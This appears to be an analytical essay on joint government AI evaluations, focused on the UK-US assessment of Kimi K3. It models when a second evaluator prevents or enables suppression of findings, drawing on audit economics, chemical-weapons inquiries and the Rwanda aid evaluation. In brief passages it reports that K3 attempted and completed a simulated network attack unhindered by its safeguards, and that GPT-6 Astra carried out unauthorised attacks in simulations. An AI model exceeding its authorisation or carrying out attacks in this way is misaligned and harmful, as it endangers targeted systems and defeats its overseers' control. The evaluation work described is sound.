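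The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself once someone gave it a way in. They cautioned that the simulated network was deliberately built with a route through it and had no active defenders or penalty for setting off alarms. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

The partners tested the American models with some safeguards switched off. That is a sensible way to compare underlying abilities, but it shows less about what criminals can use. Someone without special access would face those safeguards on an American model, whereas K3 attempted the attacks without being modified.

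The British and American institutes had also stopped separating their findings. In 2024 their labels showed which institute ran each test, but here they attributed the tests to "UK AISI / CAISI" throughout, so readers cannot tell who ran what. The Last Ones is one of UK AISI's regular tests, and CAISI had recently used ExploitBench on GLM-5.2, which suggests who ran each of those tests but does not prove it. Both institutes may have checked every result, or each may have approved numbers that the other produced.

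How far behind K3 appears also depends on which model it is compared with. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives ExploitBench scores of 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. K3's 32% is 25 points below Mythos Preview but only six to nine below the other two. These comparisons are rough, because the same model, GLM-5.2, scored 21.4% in CAISI's report and 24% in the joint one.

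The assessment appeared weeks after officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, but the American government was happy to promote its main finding. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced online that K3 remained behind America's leading models, and credited the report to CAISI alone. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) highlighted the less reassuring finding about K3's safeguards. In a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August, he also complained that the centre's results were no longer being published.

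### UK AISI's own report on open models

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published a few days before the joint assessment, gave a noticeably different impression of Chinese models than the assessment did. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models (those available only through their developers) of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The institute stressed that the gap was narrowing and that defenders had little time to prepare. In the joint assessment, the partners emphasised that K3 was "significantly below" the leading models.

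Both descriptions can be true because they are based on different measures. UK AISI looked for an older model with similar abilities and counted the months between the releases. In the K3 assessment, the partners mainly compared current scores. If the leading models suddenly improve, the difference in scores grows at once, but the delay in months may not change for some time. UK AISI had seen such a jump in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warned that its figures did not predict how soon open models would catch up with those two models.

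CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level in cyber skills with Opus 4.6, a model only four months older. But on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored well under half as much as Mythos Preview. A government could cite the four-month gap to raise alarm or the ExploitBench scores to boast.

The written findings on K3 don't give its lag behind American models in months, but the assessment includes a chart of American and Chinese models' progress. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that both trends are rising.

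GLM-5.2 is also the best available check on whether CAISI manipulated its scores, because CAISI and UK AISI tested it separately. UK AISI found it comparable to Opus 4.6 on short tasks, as CAISI did, and to the slightly older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. CAISI therefore reached nearly the same result as a foreign institute while under political pressure at home.

CAISI also took steps to be fair to the Chinese model. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that the set-up worked. For the mathematics tests, it used the developer's instructions; scores were 5% to 10% lower without them. It reported that none of the publicly known attacks it tried hijacked the model. An evaluator trying to make Chinese AI look bad would probably have skipped some of this.

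The results for DeepSeek V4-Pro seem further apart. CAISI put the model about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, and UK AISI put it five months behind on short cyber tasks. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because CAISI's covers several subjects.

### Whether the tests underrated open models

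Some of the criticism of the K3 assessment concerned the testing. K3 uses an unusually large amount of text to work through a problem, and one critic in an online discussion suspected that it had used up its allowance on The Last Ones before reaching the limit of its ability. The same critic rated it above Opus 4.8 at finding and exploiting security flaws. This is one person's judgement, but the concern is reasonable, since UK AISI acknowledged in its report that it had probably underestimated open models slightly because it had made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

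In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI tuned their testing software to an American model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so that they would not underestimate it, and warned that this could distort comparisons with OpenAI's models. They did not say how much tuning they did for K3, and a week left little time for it.

It is hard to know how much a larger allowance would have helped. In the Network's July 2025 exercise, doubling the allowance made almost no difference, but UK AISI warned that this might not hold for more capable models. UK AISI's 2026 study of computing power suggests that the allowance does matter, since raising it changed how fast the leading models appeared to improve. K3's one complete attack shows that it could finish within the limit, but not how often it would succeed with a higher one.

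If open models did score too low, it may be because testers have more practice with American models or less time with Chinese ones, rather than because of politics. The error would still favour American companies.

The evidence on K3 was also limited. UK AISI had just described its comparisons on simulated networks as weaker evidence, because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The K3 assessment used one simulated network and one set of exploit tasks, and only the exploit tasks counted towards K3's overall score. UK AISI had planned to test K3 on the same basis as the other open models once it could download it. Moonshot later released the weights, as reported in TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and the partners updated their assessment on 12 August. But in late November, UK AISI still listed no separate report on K3 among its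 publications.

### The evidence for slanting

Such a report would have helped readers judge whether the partnership with CAISI affected what UK AISI was willing to write. Without it, the two July reports are hard to compare, because they cover different models and UK AISI used a wider range of tests when it worked alone. The change in emphasis could reflect American influence, the sudden improvement of the leading models, or the difference between a report on a trend and a report on one new release.

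UK AISI's own one-line summary of the joint assessment also emphasised that K3 trailed the leading American models. Its staff may have agreed with the wording, or they may have wanted to be polite to a partner. Drafts and correspondence could show which, but neither institute has published any.

The partners avoided the crudest kind of slanting by disclosing K3's lead over GLM-5.2, its successful attack and the limits of their tests. A careful reader could therefore reach a less triumphant conclusion than Lutnick did. Someone who saw only the headline finding would miss most of these details.

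The choice of models is more troubling than the wording. The joint reports moved from American to Chinese models, as CAISI's own reports had, so the public has no joint assessment of the newest American models, however accurate the K3 report is. K3 was also an easy case for the partnership, because neither government had an obvious reason to protect Moonshot.

UK AISI has continued to publish unwelcome findings about American companies on its own. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The American centre did not sign the report, and UK AISI could publish it without that signature.

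## When a second signature protects a finding and when it adds a veto

If UK AISI and the American centre had tested GPT-6 Astra together under a contract requiring both to approve publication, the American centre could have kept the result secret by not responding to a request for approval. Adding an institution can therefore make a finding harder or easier to suppress, depending on whose approval is needed to publish it.

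### Publication rules and suppression

Suppose that n institutions test a model and find something alarming. Each has a probability p of being captured, independently of the others, and a captured institution always tries to keep the finding secret. If each has a right of separate publication, meaning that it may publish its own results without the others' consent, the finding stays secret only if all of them are captured. The probability of that is

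pⁿ

Under a unanimity rule, nothing appears unless every institution agrees, so one captured member is enough to block publication. The probability of having at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.2, an institution working alone suppresses the finding 20% of the time. With two institutions, the suppression rate is 4% if each can publish separately and 36% if both must agree to publish. With ten, the size of the international Network, the rates are practically zero and 89%. Nobody has measured p for AI evaluators, and 0.2 is only an illustration, but for any p between 0 and 1, suppression is less likely with a right of separate publication than with one institution working alone, and more likely under a unanimity rule.

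A majority rule falls in between. If two of three institutions must agree to publish, the finding goes unpublished when at least two are captured. The probability of that is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or 10.4%, about half the risk of relying on one institution but more than twice the risk with two institutions that can each publish alone.

The choice of rule matters even more when the partners are unequal. Suppose a fairly robust institute with a 10% chance of capture works with a weak partner that has a 40% chance. If each can publish separately, the risk of suppression falls from 10% to 4%, so even a weak partner helps. If both must agree to publish, the risk rises to 46%.

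### Slanting and a combined rule

A captured institution may prefer to publish something misleading under the joint name, in which case the two risks are reversed. If either partner can use the joint name without the other's approval, one captured partner is enough, and the risk is 36%. If both must approve the text, both have to be captured, and the risk is 4%.

That 4% is optimistic if the partners have no right to publish separately. A captured partner can then refuse to sign anything but a softened report, and the honest partner may well agree because a mild warning seems better than none. This threat is much weaker if the honest partner can publish its own results.

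The best arrangement is therefore to require unanimity for the joint text and let each institution publish its own results separately.

| Rule (p = 0.2) | Finding suppressed | Joint text slanted |
|---|---|---|
| One institution alone | 20% | 20% (its own text) |
| Two; either may use the joint name | 4% | 36% |
| Two; unanimity for everything | 36% | 4%, or more if the honest partner compromises |
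| Three; any two may publish | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Two; unanimity for the joint text, separate publication of own results | 4% | 4% |

The combined rule assumes that each institution has results of its own to publish, which an embedded evaluator may lack. The 2024 joint reports would have been easier to split than the one on Kimi K3. The rule also assumes that no contract with the developer overrides the right to publish, that an honest institution will use that right, and that readers will notice. It doesn't stop a captured institution from issuing a slanted report under its own name. Readers may then have to decide which of two contradictory reports to believe.

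### Honest mistakes

Institutions might want a veto for respectable reasons, since partners also make mistakes. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied groups whose members all want the same thing but sometimes misjudge a project. If each member approves a project with probability a, and the project needs k approvals out of n, its chance of going ahead is

Σ C(n, j) aʲ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

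where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. A higher k blocks more bad projects and also more good ones. Majority rule is best if members are equally prone to both errors and a project picked at random is worth nothing on average. A stricter rule makes sense when bad projects are common or costly and members tend to approve too much. When a group grows, the best k usually rises by less than the number of new members. Unanimity, which raises k by one for every newcomer, will sooner or later be too strict.

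For two decision-makers, Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, gives the condition under which requiring both approvals beats requiring either one:

(1 − ν)(1 − e₁)e₁V > ν(1 − e₂)e₂W

Here ν is the share of good projects, W the value of a good one, V the damage from a bad one, e₁ the chance of approving a bad project and e₂ the chance of rejecting a good one. Publishing a finding can be treated as a project. If 80% of draft findings are true and both errors are equally likely, a veto is worth having only if publishing a false finding does more than four times as much harm as publishing a true one does good. A report that wrongly accuses a company of releasing a weapon could do that much harm. An error in a routine table of scores is less likely to, because someone can correct it later.

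### When the same pressure reaches everyone

All these figures depend on independence. Suppose instead that some shared cause, such as a common funder or a developer that gives both institutions access, captures them together with probability 0.1. To keep each institution's total risk at 0.2, its separate risk when the shared cause is absent must be (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.11. The probability that both are captured is then

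0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11² ≈ 0.11

The risk of suppression with separate publication has almost tripled, from 4% to 11%, although neither institution is more likely to be captured than before. Under a unanimity rule, the risk falls from 36% to 29% because the two institutions now tend to be captured together, but it is still far higher than the 11% with separate publication.

Adding more partners of the same sort barely helps, because the shared cause keeps the risk at 10% or more however many there are. Ten institutions that depend on one developer for access are therefore easier to silence than two independent ones. Institutes in different countries answer to different ministers, which protects them from an order like the one reportedly given to the American centre, but not from pressure by a developer they both rely on for access.

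### The price of silence

A fixed p also leaves out the choices of whoever wants the finding suppressed. They will look for the cheapest institution to influence, and may give up if the total price is too high. In *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, Besley and Prat (2006) worked out the price for a government that wants to silence the press.

In their model, n news outlets hold proof that the government is bad. They can hide the proof but cannot invent any. An outlet that breaks the story alone earns a, and if m outlets publish, each earns a/m. The government privately offers each outlet a benefit in return for silence. Suppose all the outlets are about to accept. Any one of them that refused would have the story to itself and earn the full a, so the government must offer every outlet that much, even though each would have earned only a/n if all had published. The total bill is

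nτa

where τ measures how difficult it is to pass benefits to the press. The government pays if the bill is below r, the value to it of staying in office.

If silence is worth 10 to the government and each outlet costs 4, it will buy off two outlets for 8 but not three, which would cost 12. Under a unanimity rule, it would need to buy only one member for 4, however many signed. The evidence from real media is suggestive at best. In a sample of 88 countries, Besley and Prat found that heads of government had been in office for an average of 12.4 years where the state owned a large share of the newspapers, and 5.2 years elsewhere. They warn against reading this as cause and effect.

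Governments can also reward silence with access. In another version of the model, the government offers interviews, which are worth less to each outlet as more outlets get them. It can silence the press only if an interview shared among all n outlets is still worth more than the exclusive story. Early access to an unreleased AI model is a similar gift and is easy for the developer to give. But a scientist may find that access nearly as useful when five other institutes have it too. If so, adding evaluators offers less protection than adding newspapers.

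When the outlets in the model choose how much to spend on investigation, the government captures only the best ones, because it has no reason to pay outlets that have found nothing. By the same logic, if a partner in a joint evaluation cannot discover the alarming result for itself, its signature adds no protection. Several Network members were in roughly this position when others ran the models for them.

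More competition may even make capture cheaper. *Corruption via media capture* compares one outlet with two and allows that an outlet may struggle to expose corruption while its rival cooperates with the government. If exposing it alone is hard enough, each outlet gains so little by refusing that the government can capture both for less than it would pay if there were only one. A small institute that contradicts an official all-clear could face the same problem if few people would believe it.

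### Setting evaluators to check each other

Economists have also asked how an employer can stop auditors from taking bribes. In Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, shareholders rely on imperfect audits to learn what a manager knows. The manager can bribe an internal auditor, who costs nothing to use. An external auditor costs money and, by assumption, never colludes. Heavier punishment can backfire in this model, because a manager who faces a larger penalty will pay more to escape it, which makes the auditor more expensive to keep honest. If a bad evaluation could block an AI model's release, the developer would have more reason to win over the evaluator.

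Kofman and Lawarrée's later model, *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (1996), drops the incorruptible outsider and uses two supervisors who would both take a bribe. An employee is hiding something worth π to him. Both supervisors are certain to discover it and obtain proof, then report at the same time without talking to each other. The employee can spend at most π on bribes, so if he splits the money evenly, each supervisor gets a bribe B of at most π/2. If the reports disagree, the employer pays the truthful supervisor a reward R and imposes a punishment P on the liar.

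Let π be 10, so that each bribe is at most 5, and let R and P both be 6. A supervisor who expects the other to lie gets 5 for lying or 6 for telling the truth. A supervisor who expects the other to be honest gets 5 − 6 = −1 for lying and 0 for telling the truth. Honesty is better in both cases, and this holds whenever R and P are both larger than B. The employer doesn't have to pay the reward, because both supervisors tell the truth and their reports never disagree.

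Hiring two supervisors every time is expensive, so Kofman and Lawarrée asked what happens if the employer sends the second one only sometimes. If supervisors never learn whether they are first or second, the employer cannot rule out collusion, however harsh the punishment, because each expects the other to take the bribe too and so nobody expects to be caught. If they always know, collusion is still possible, because the employee can concentrate his money on the second supervisor. The employer can prevent collusion by telling the second supervisor only some of the time. A supervisor who knows that a colleague has already taken a bribe can collect the reward for certain, and the employee cannot tell which supervisors know. When π = 10 and the employer sends a second supervisor half the time and tells that supervisor in half of those cases, a reward of 9 and any punishment above 21 are enough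 to prevent collusion.

Kofman and Lawarrée had in mind bodies such as the American tax authority, whose files outsiders cannot legally see. Classified AI testing has the same problem, and a government could have a second team repeat some of the tests at random. In other respects, the model fits joint evaluations badly. It works only if the supervisors cannot communicate, and collusion becomes more likely if they meet repeatedly. There are few AI institutes, and they work together repeatedly and compare notes to find errors.

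Honest evaluators also disagree. The supervisors in the model see the truth perfectly, but two honest testers who are each right 80% of the time will contradict each other in 32% of cases. Punishing every disagreement would mostly teach them to agree. But with a single joint text, the employer in the model could no longer catch a liar by comparing two reports.

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, instead divide the work between regulators. A regulator who sees everything knows how much a firm has to hide and can charge accordingly for silence. If two regulators each see only part, neither knows what the other has found. Each then has to ask for a bribe small enough that the firm would accept it whatever the other part looks like, and the government can outbid a small bribe more cheaply. A regulator who reports honestly also unintentionally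 makes it harder for the other to collude.

For AI, this would mean giving one institute the biology tests and another the cyber tests. Dividing the tests limits which findings a captured institute can compromise, but it gives that institute sole control over its subject and leaves no partner able to repeat its work. Duplicating the tests protects against suppression better if both partners can publish.

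Laffont, reviewing this research a year later, called its assumption that separated regulators don't collude a major weakness. If they collude perfectly, the government in effect has one regulator again. He thought that secrets between them would usually make collusion imperfect, but warned that people who supervise each other can easily trade favours. AI companies that test each other's models are clearly in that position.

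Most of these models share Laffont and Tirole's assumption that evidence is "hard". *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* gives experimental results as an example of hard information and subjective assessment as an example of soft. AI evaluations contain both. An institute that publishes alone can show its scores and records, but if the partners disagree over whether a model is "significantly below" its rivals, the institute can only offer its own judgement against its partner's.

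Incentives also cost money, because an employer who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones has to reward both for refusing bribes. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) weigh that expense against the deterrence lost when dishonest auditors take bribes, and say that tolerating some collusion may be the better choice.

### How much a second result should persuade

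Suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the model is dangerous. A "dangerous" result is then four times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one (0.8/0.2). By Bayes' rule, a reader who began with even odds should now put the odds of danger at 4 to 1. A second independent test with the same result multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, which raises the probability of danger from 80% to 94%.

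If the second test gives the opposite answer, the two results cancel out and the odds return to 1 to 1. An interested party can therefore slant a joint report considerably by leaving out one of two conflicting results, even if it changes no numbers in the other.

Shared benchmarks, software and prompts make the second result less informative. Suppose each test is right with probability 0.8, and half the time the second test repeats the first, faults included, while otherwise it is independent. Both tests are then right with probability 0.72 and wrong in the same way with probability 0.12, so their agreement favors the finding by only 6 to 1. If the tests share everything, agreement favors it by 4 to 1, the same as one test.

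Capture has the same effect on how much an all-clear should raise confidence in a model's safety. If the tests are perfect, honest institutions report what they find, and captured ones always declare the model harmless, then with p = 0.2 one all-clear multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 5, and two independent ones multiply them by 25. With the shared cause described above, two all-clears multiply the odds by only 9, and no number of additional signatures can raise that factor above 10.

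### Free riding, delay and diffused blame

The calculation for separate publication assumed that every honest institution would speak up. But an institution that publishes may lose access to the next model, so each would rather have a partner take that risk. Suppose each honest institution values publication at 10, whoever publishes, and loses 5 if it publishes itself. A lone institution would always publish. If there are two, and they follow the same strategy but cannot coordinate, each publishes half the time and the finding stays secret in a quarter of cases. With ten, it stays secret in 46%. (The general formula is (c/v)ⁿ⁄⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾, where c is the loss from publishing, v is the value of publication, and n is the number of institutions.) Partners can avoid this by agreeing before the tests that each will publish its results on a fixed date, so that nobody has to volunteer.

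The two evaluators may also put less effort into testing if each expects the other to catch its mistakes. Sah and Stiglitz kept each member's error rate fixed for simplicity, but acknowledged that it would generally depend on how the group is organised.

Larger groups are also slower. Sah and Stiglitz note that if members have to exchange information in pairs, the time required for n members grows with n(n − 1), so ten institutions need 45 times as long as two. The partners in the Kimi K3 assessment published within a week of the model's release, which ten governments negotiating every sentence could hardly have done. Under a unanimity rule, a captured member can also use this slowness to block a report without openly refusing to approve it, by asking for more reviews until the model is out of date.

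Outsiders will then struggle to know whom to blame. If a report from two institutions goes unpublished under a unanimity rule and p = 0.2, the probability that a particular partner was captured rises from 20% to 56%. With ten institutions it rises only to 22%, so an outsider learns almost nothing about any one of them. A minister who wants to suppress a finding would risk less by blocking it inside a large group than by ordering the country's own institute to stay silent, unless the group publishes the names of members that withhold consent.

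## Joint audits and investigations in other fields

Governments have published joint AI evaluations only since 2024, and nobody is known to have tried to suppress one. Company auditors have worked in pairs for decades. Weapons inspectors and aid agencies have also issued joint reports, and in some of them they accused powerful governments. Their records give some idea of whether a second institution helps as much in practice as it does in the models.

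### Two auditors for one set of accounts

France has required listed companies to have two auditors since 1966. According to *Joint Audit in France* (2022), a paper by H3C, the country's audit regulator at the time, the state introduced the rule after serious failures in auditing and company management, to improve audits and make auditors more independent. In 1984 and 2003 it extended the requirement to other organizations, including banks, political parties and companies that publish accounts for a whole group. Auditors who disagree can issue individual opinions, as El Hamdi notes in a student thesis, so in principle the arrangement resembles a joint text with a right of separate publication.

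Researchers cannot observe audit quality directly, so most study accruals instead. A company's profit includes money it has earned but not yet received, and leaves out spending that belongs to future years. Accruals are the resulting difference between profit and cash flow. Researchers estimate how large accruals should be for a given kind of company and call the remainder "abnormal". If abnormal accruals raise profits greatly, managers may be overstating them and auditors may be allowing it.

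*Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement* (Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen, 2009) used this measure to compare pairs of auditors within France. Companies with one auditor from the Big Four (the four largest accounting firms) had smaller profit-raising abnormal accruals than companies with none, and the difference was larger for companies with two. But every company in the comparison was subject to joint audit, so the results show that stronger auditors are associated with better accounts, but cannot show that two auditors are better than one. Companies also chose their own auditors, and those with less family control and more widely spread ownership were more likely to hire a Big Four firm. These companies may have kept more careful accounts whichever auditors they hired.

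Denmark offers a better comparison because it had a similar rule and dropped it. The French regulator, now called H2A, blames the failure of the Danish system on the lack of a rule for dividing the work. In the 1990s one auditor increasingly did most of it. In the worst cases, the other became what Danes called a "lunch auditor", who attended a few meetings, read the plan and the summary, and signed. H2A's *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark* adds that such cases were apparently not widespread. After a big financial scandal at a listed company, the Danish parliament passed a law in 2001 that made the second auditor optional from 2005. H2A oversees the surviving French system, so it has a reason to blame the details of the Danish system rather than joint auditing itself. Still, the scandal happened while the rule was in force, so requiring a second auditor evidently did not prevent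 it.

Most Danish companies gave up the second auditor as soon as they could. H2A reports that 68% of listed companies chose a single auditor in 2005, while Lobo (2013) cites research in which 24% kept two. By 2015, none of the 100 largest Danish companies had a joint audit, according to *Joint Audit*, a summary of the evidence by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC).

Holm and Thinggaard (2014), in *Leaving a joint audit system*, found short-term fee reductions for companies that switched from joint to single audits. There is little sign that the companies' accounts got worse. Among Danish listed companies outside the financial sector, joint audits were associated with higher fees between 2002 and 2010, but not with significantly different abnormal accruals. *From joint to single audits* combines a survey of Danish finance chiefs with a test of accruals in the year the joint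 audit requirement ended and the two years after it. Most of the finance chiefs thought that a single Big Four firm did as good a job as a pair that included one or two Big Four firms, and the test found no difference in accruals.

A finance chief's opinion is weak evidence on this point, since auditors are supposed to check the finance chief's own work. Accruals are also a better measure of how much companies routinely flatter their accounts than of what happens when a company presses its auditor to hide something disastrous. Such cases are rare, so a second auditor might matter in them without changing the average. The Danish evidence therefore makes it unlikely that joint audits greatly improve routine accuracy, but it provides little information about whether they withstand pressure from the company.

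The results from Sweden, where joint audits are voluntary, are more favourable. Lobo describes work by Zerni and colleagues (2012) that linked joint audits to higher audit quality. However, companies that volunteer for a second auditor may simply have less to hide, as may AI developers that invite a second evaluator.

### How two auditors can do less work than one

A second auditor can make an audit worse. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, modeled a big firm and a small firm auditing a company together. In their model, each firm has a reason to leave work to the other, and the evidence they collect can be less precise than that from a single audit.

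A simpler hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose that an hour of work costs an auditor 1, and that the expected loss from a missed error is 10,000 divided by the total number of hours spent on the audit. An auditor working alone for x hours would want to minimise

x + 10,000/x

and would work 100 hours. If two auditors split the loss equally, each sets its own hours against a loss of only 5,000/x, where x is now their combined hours. They stop at √5,000, or about 71 hours between them. If one auditor works even slightly more cheaply than the other, it will do all the work and the other will do none, which is lunch auditing in its pure form. Making each of them liable for the full loss brings the total back to 100 hours, but that is still no more than one auditor would have done alone.

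One way to keep a joint auditor from leaving the work to the other is to prescribe a share for each. In France, the auditors' main professional association repeatedly tightened its rules to stop large audit networks from getting around the joint audit requirement. In AI testing, the British and American institutes labelled the results they published in 2024 by institute, which shows that both did some of the work. Their results on Kimi K3 are unlabelled, so readers can't tell from them whether both institutes contributed.

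Lobo also mentions "internal opinion shopping", in which a company takes a difficult question to whichever of its two auditors is likely to be more lenient. An AI developer with two evaluators could do something similar by giving the more lenient one more time or better access. The evaluators could guard against this by showing each other all their correspondence with the developer.

### The British argument over cost and competition

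In 2019 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority called for joint audits of companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest on the London Stock Exchange. The European Commission had suggested compulsory joint audits in 2010, mainly to reduce the Big Four accounting firms' dominance of the market by giving smaller firms experience with large clients. The Commission abandoned the idea after a consultation in which Denmark's experience counted against the proposal.

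Much of the British argument was about cost, and estimates varied widely. Mazars, an accounting firm outside the Big Four that could expect to gain clients, estimated the extra cost at 2.5% to 5% of the total in its *Joint Audit*, based on the fee budgets of only two large French groups. IFAC compared 110 large French companies with the companies in Britain's FTSE 100 in 2017 and found that audits cost 10% to 28% more in France for all but the largest. In The CFO's *Joint audits*, the researchers André and Schatt estimated the difference for French companies that hired two Big Four firms at about 40% in one comparison and 80% in another.

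Mazars tried to measure the right thing, the hours that the second auditor added, but it had a stake in the answer and a tiny sample. The larger samples compare French and British audits, whose prices may differ for reasons unrelated to the number of auditors. IFAC called the evidence on quality "unclear" and quoted a review that recommended more research before any country based a policy on it. In 2021 the British government proposed a milder version of the joint audit, in which a smaller firm would audit some of a group's subsidiaries while one main auditor remained responsible for the whole audit.

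The competition argument also applies to AI testing. If a government silences the only institute able to test for dangerous cyber abilities, nobody can take over. A second institute that has already been doing some of the testing has the staff and software to continue. This benefit would not show up in a comparison of reports from years when no institute was silenced.

Accounting is a weak guide to AI in other ways. Listed companies must by law publish audited accounts, and an auditor's refusal to sign causes immediate alarm. An AI developer can usually decline an outside test without breaking any law, and few people will notice. Auditors also have detailed standards for correct accounts, while AI evaluators are still working out how to measure what they are looking for. The two fields are most alike in their financial conflicts of interest, since companies pay their own auditors.

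### Chemical weapons in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the international ban on these weapons, inspects sites and documents suspected attacks. In August 2015 the UN Security Council created a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to establish who was responsible for the attacks the OPCW had documented in Syria. The vote was unanimous, according to UN News' *Security Council fails to extend mandate of panel*, so it had the support of Russia, the Syrian government's ally.

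A year later the investigators blamed the Syrian government for at least two attacks, in Talmenes in April 2014 and in Sarmin in March 2015 (Fanack, *No accountability for chemical attacks in Syria*). They blamed the Islamic State group for others. The Council still renewed their mandate for another year after these first findings against an ally of a permanent member.

The crisis followed an attack that killed dozens of people in the opposition-held town of Khan Sheikhoun on 4 April 2017. The investigators' report was due by 26 October, and their mandate expired on 17 November. Russia wanted to discuss the report before voting on another renewal, according to Gulf Times' *Russia vetoes inquiry over Syria gas attacks*, but the Council rejected its request for a delay and voted on 24 October. Any of the five permanent members can block a resolution by voting against it, and Russia did so three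 times in less than four weeks.

| Date in 2017 | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | One more year (US) | 11 | Russia, Bolivia | China, Kazakhstan |
| 16 November | One more year (US) | 11 | Russia, Bolivia | China, Egypt |
| 17 November | 30 more days (Japan) | 12 | Russia, Bolivia | China |

Between the first two votes, the investigators published their report, which blamed the Syrian government for using the nerve agent sarin in Khan Sheikhoun. Russian officials disputed this at a press conference in Moscow on 2 November. Russia rejected the findings as illegitimate and argued that the investigation needed substantial reform to continue, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*.

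Russia vetoed even Japan's short extension, which also dealt with reform, and this makes it harder to believe that the investigation's methods were Russia's main concern. According to the United Nations account of the last vote, Japan's draft would have asked the heads of the two organisations to submit proposals within 20 days on the investigation's structure and methods, reflecting Council members' views. A state that pays for an investigation may still reasonably want to read the results before extending it, and Russia did offer its own draft on 16 November, which got four votes.

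The finding on Khan Sheikhoun was released because the Security Council had no vote on the text and the first veto came too late to stop the report. The joint investigation itself was ended, because it depended on a single mandate that any permanent member could end. Adding the OPCW to the UN brought in chemists and inspectors but not a second source of authority. In the publication models, the two partners count as one institution under that kind of pressure because they had a shared cause of failure.

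The OPCW had its own authority but had not yet used it to identify attackers. In June 2018 its member states, none of which has a veto, voted to let it do so. A partner with a separate mandate can therefore continue the work after the joint body ends, although in this case it took seven months and a political campaign to arrange.

The partnership helped accuracy by separating two steps. The OPCW established what had happened at a site, and the joint investigators then worked out who had done it, so the two steps relied on different people. It is harder to judge whether adding a second organisation's name made people believe the findings. It did not persuade Russia, and adding more organisations probably wouldn't have either. Eleven or twelve of the Security Council's 15 members wanted the investigation to continue, but states vote with their allies as well as on the evidence.

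AI evaluators are in a similar position when their access agreement comes up for renewal just as they are about to publish. They could set the publication date well before the agreement ends, which was the one part of the timing that worked in Syria. The comparison is limited because the investigators in Syria were assigning blame for a war crime, and AI companies have so far been much more willing to give evaluators access than the Syrian government was to accept guilt.

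### The evaluation of aid to Rwanda

In September 1994, two months after the genocide in Rwanda, the Danish aid agency Danida proposed that donors jointly evaluate the world's response. It took the idea to a group of evaluation experts at the OECD's Development Assistance Committee, where some member governments did not support it. Danida then invited anyone interested to a meeting in Copenhagen and started the evaluation outside the committee. John Borton, who led one of the studies, describes how it began in Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Joint Evaluation of Emergency Assistance to Rwanda*. Reluctant governments could keep the evaluation from becoming an official OECD project, but they could not stop others from going ahead.

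The steering committee had nearly 40 members, including 19 national aid agencies, UN bodies, the Red Cross and private charities. They paid for the work through voluntary contributions, and 52 researchers and consultants produced four studies and a summary for $1.7 million. According to the summary volume, *The International Response to Conflict and Genocide* (Eriksson, 1996), the sponsors agreed the questions, budgets and deadlines with the teams. The teams had to give "full and fair consideration" to the sponsors' comments, but they alone were responsible for the content of their reports.

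The teams used this freedom to criticise the sponsors. They found that foreign governments and others had ignored or misread clear signs of preparation for genocide, and had failed to stop it once it began because they hesitated to send and equip peacekeepers. Eriksson concluded that "humanitarian action substituted for political action". The teams judged the aid operation less harshly, although they thought better planning and coordination would have saved more lives.

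The teams circulated their drafts in October 1995, and in December France suspended its participation in the steering committee. Eriksson's report notes this in a footnote without giving a reason. France had been closely involved in Rwanda, and the timing suggests that it disliked the drafts, but the public record does not confirm this. The other sponsors published in March 1996 as planned, with events in Geneva, New York, Nairobi and London. Under a unanimity rule, one unhappy government could have held up the report for months, but here it could only leave publicly.

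The report also reached French politics through the National Assembly's 1998 inquiry into Rwanda, which cited it twice. A Belgian Senate inquiry cited it 14 times, and one by the Organisation of African Unity 43 times. These counts come from *Lessons from Rwanda* (Borton and Eriksson, 2004), which also found references to the evaluation in 37 of 64 books, articles and reports on the genocide and related subjects. People interviewed for the study thought that the broad steering committee had given the findings political weight, because the organisations under criticism were also sponsors. This is some of the most direct evidence in any field that joint sponsorship makes people more willing to believe a report. However, Borton and Eriksson were reviewing their own work, at the request of the ministry that had started the evaluation.

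The work had nearly 40 sponsors, but not every part of it was independent. The US aid agency's evaluation centre helped produce the study on rebuilding Rwanda, and one official, Krishna Kumar, was both a lead author of the study and the manager responsible for overseeing it. African researchers did some of the background work but had almost no other part in the studies, which the steering committee called a deficiency. A panel of African experts did comment on the drafts. Even a large group of sponsors can overlook the same problems if most of them are rich donors or organisations that depend on those donors.

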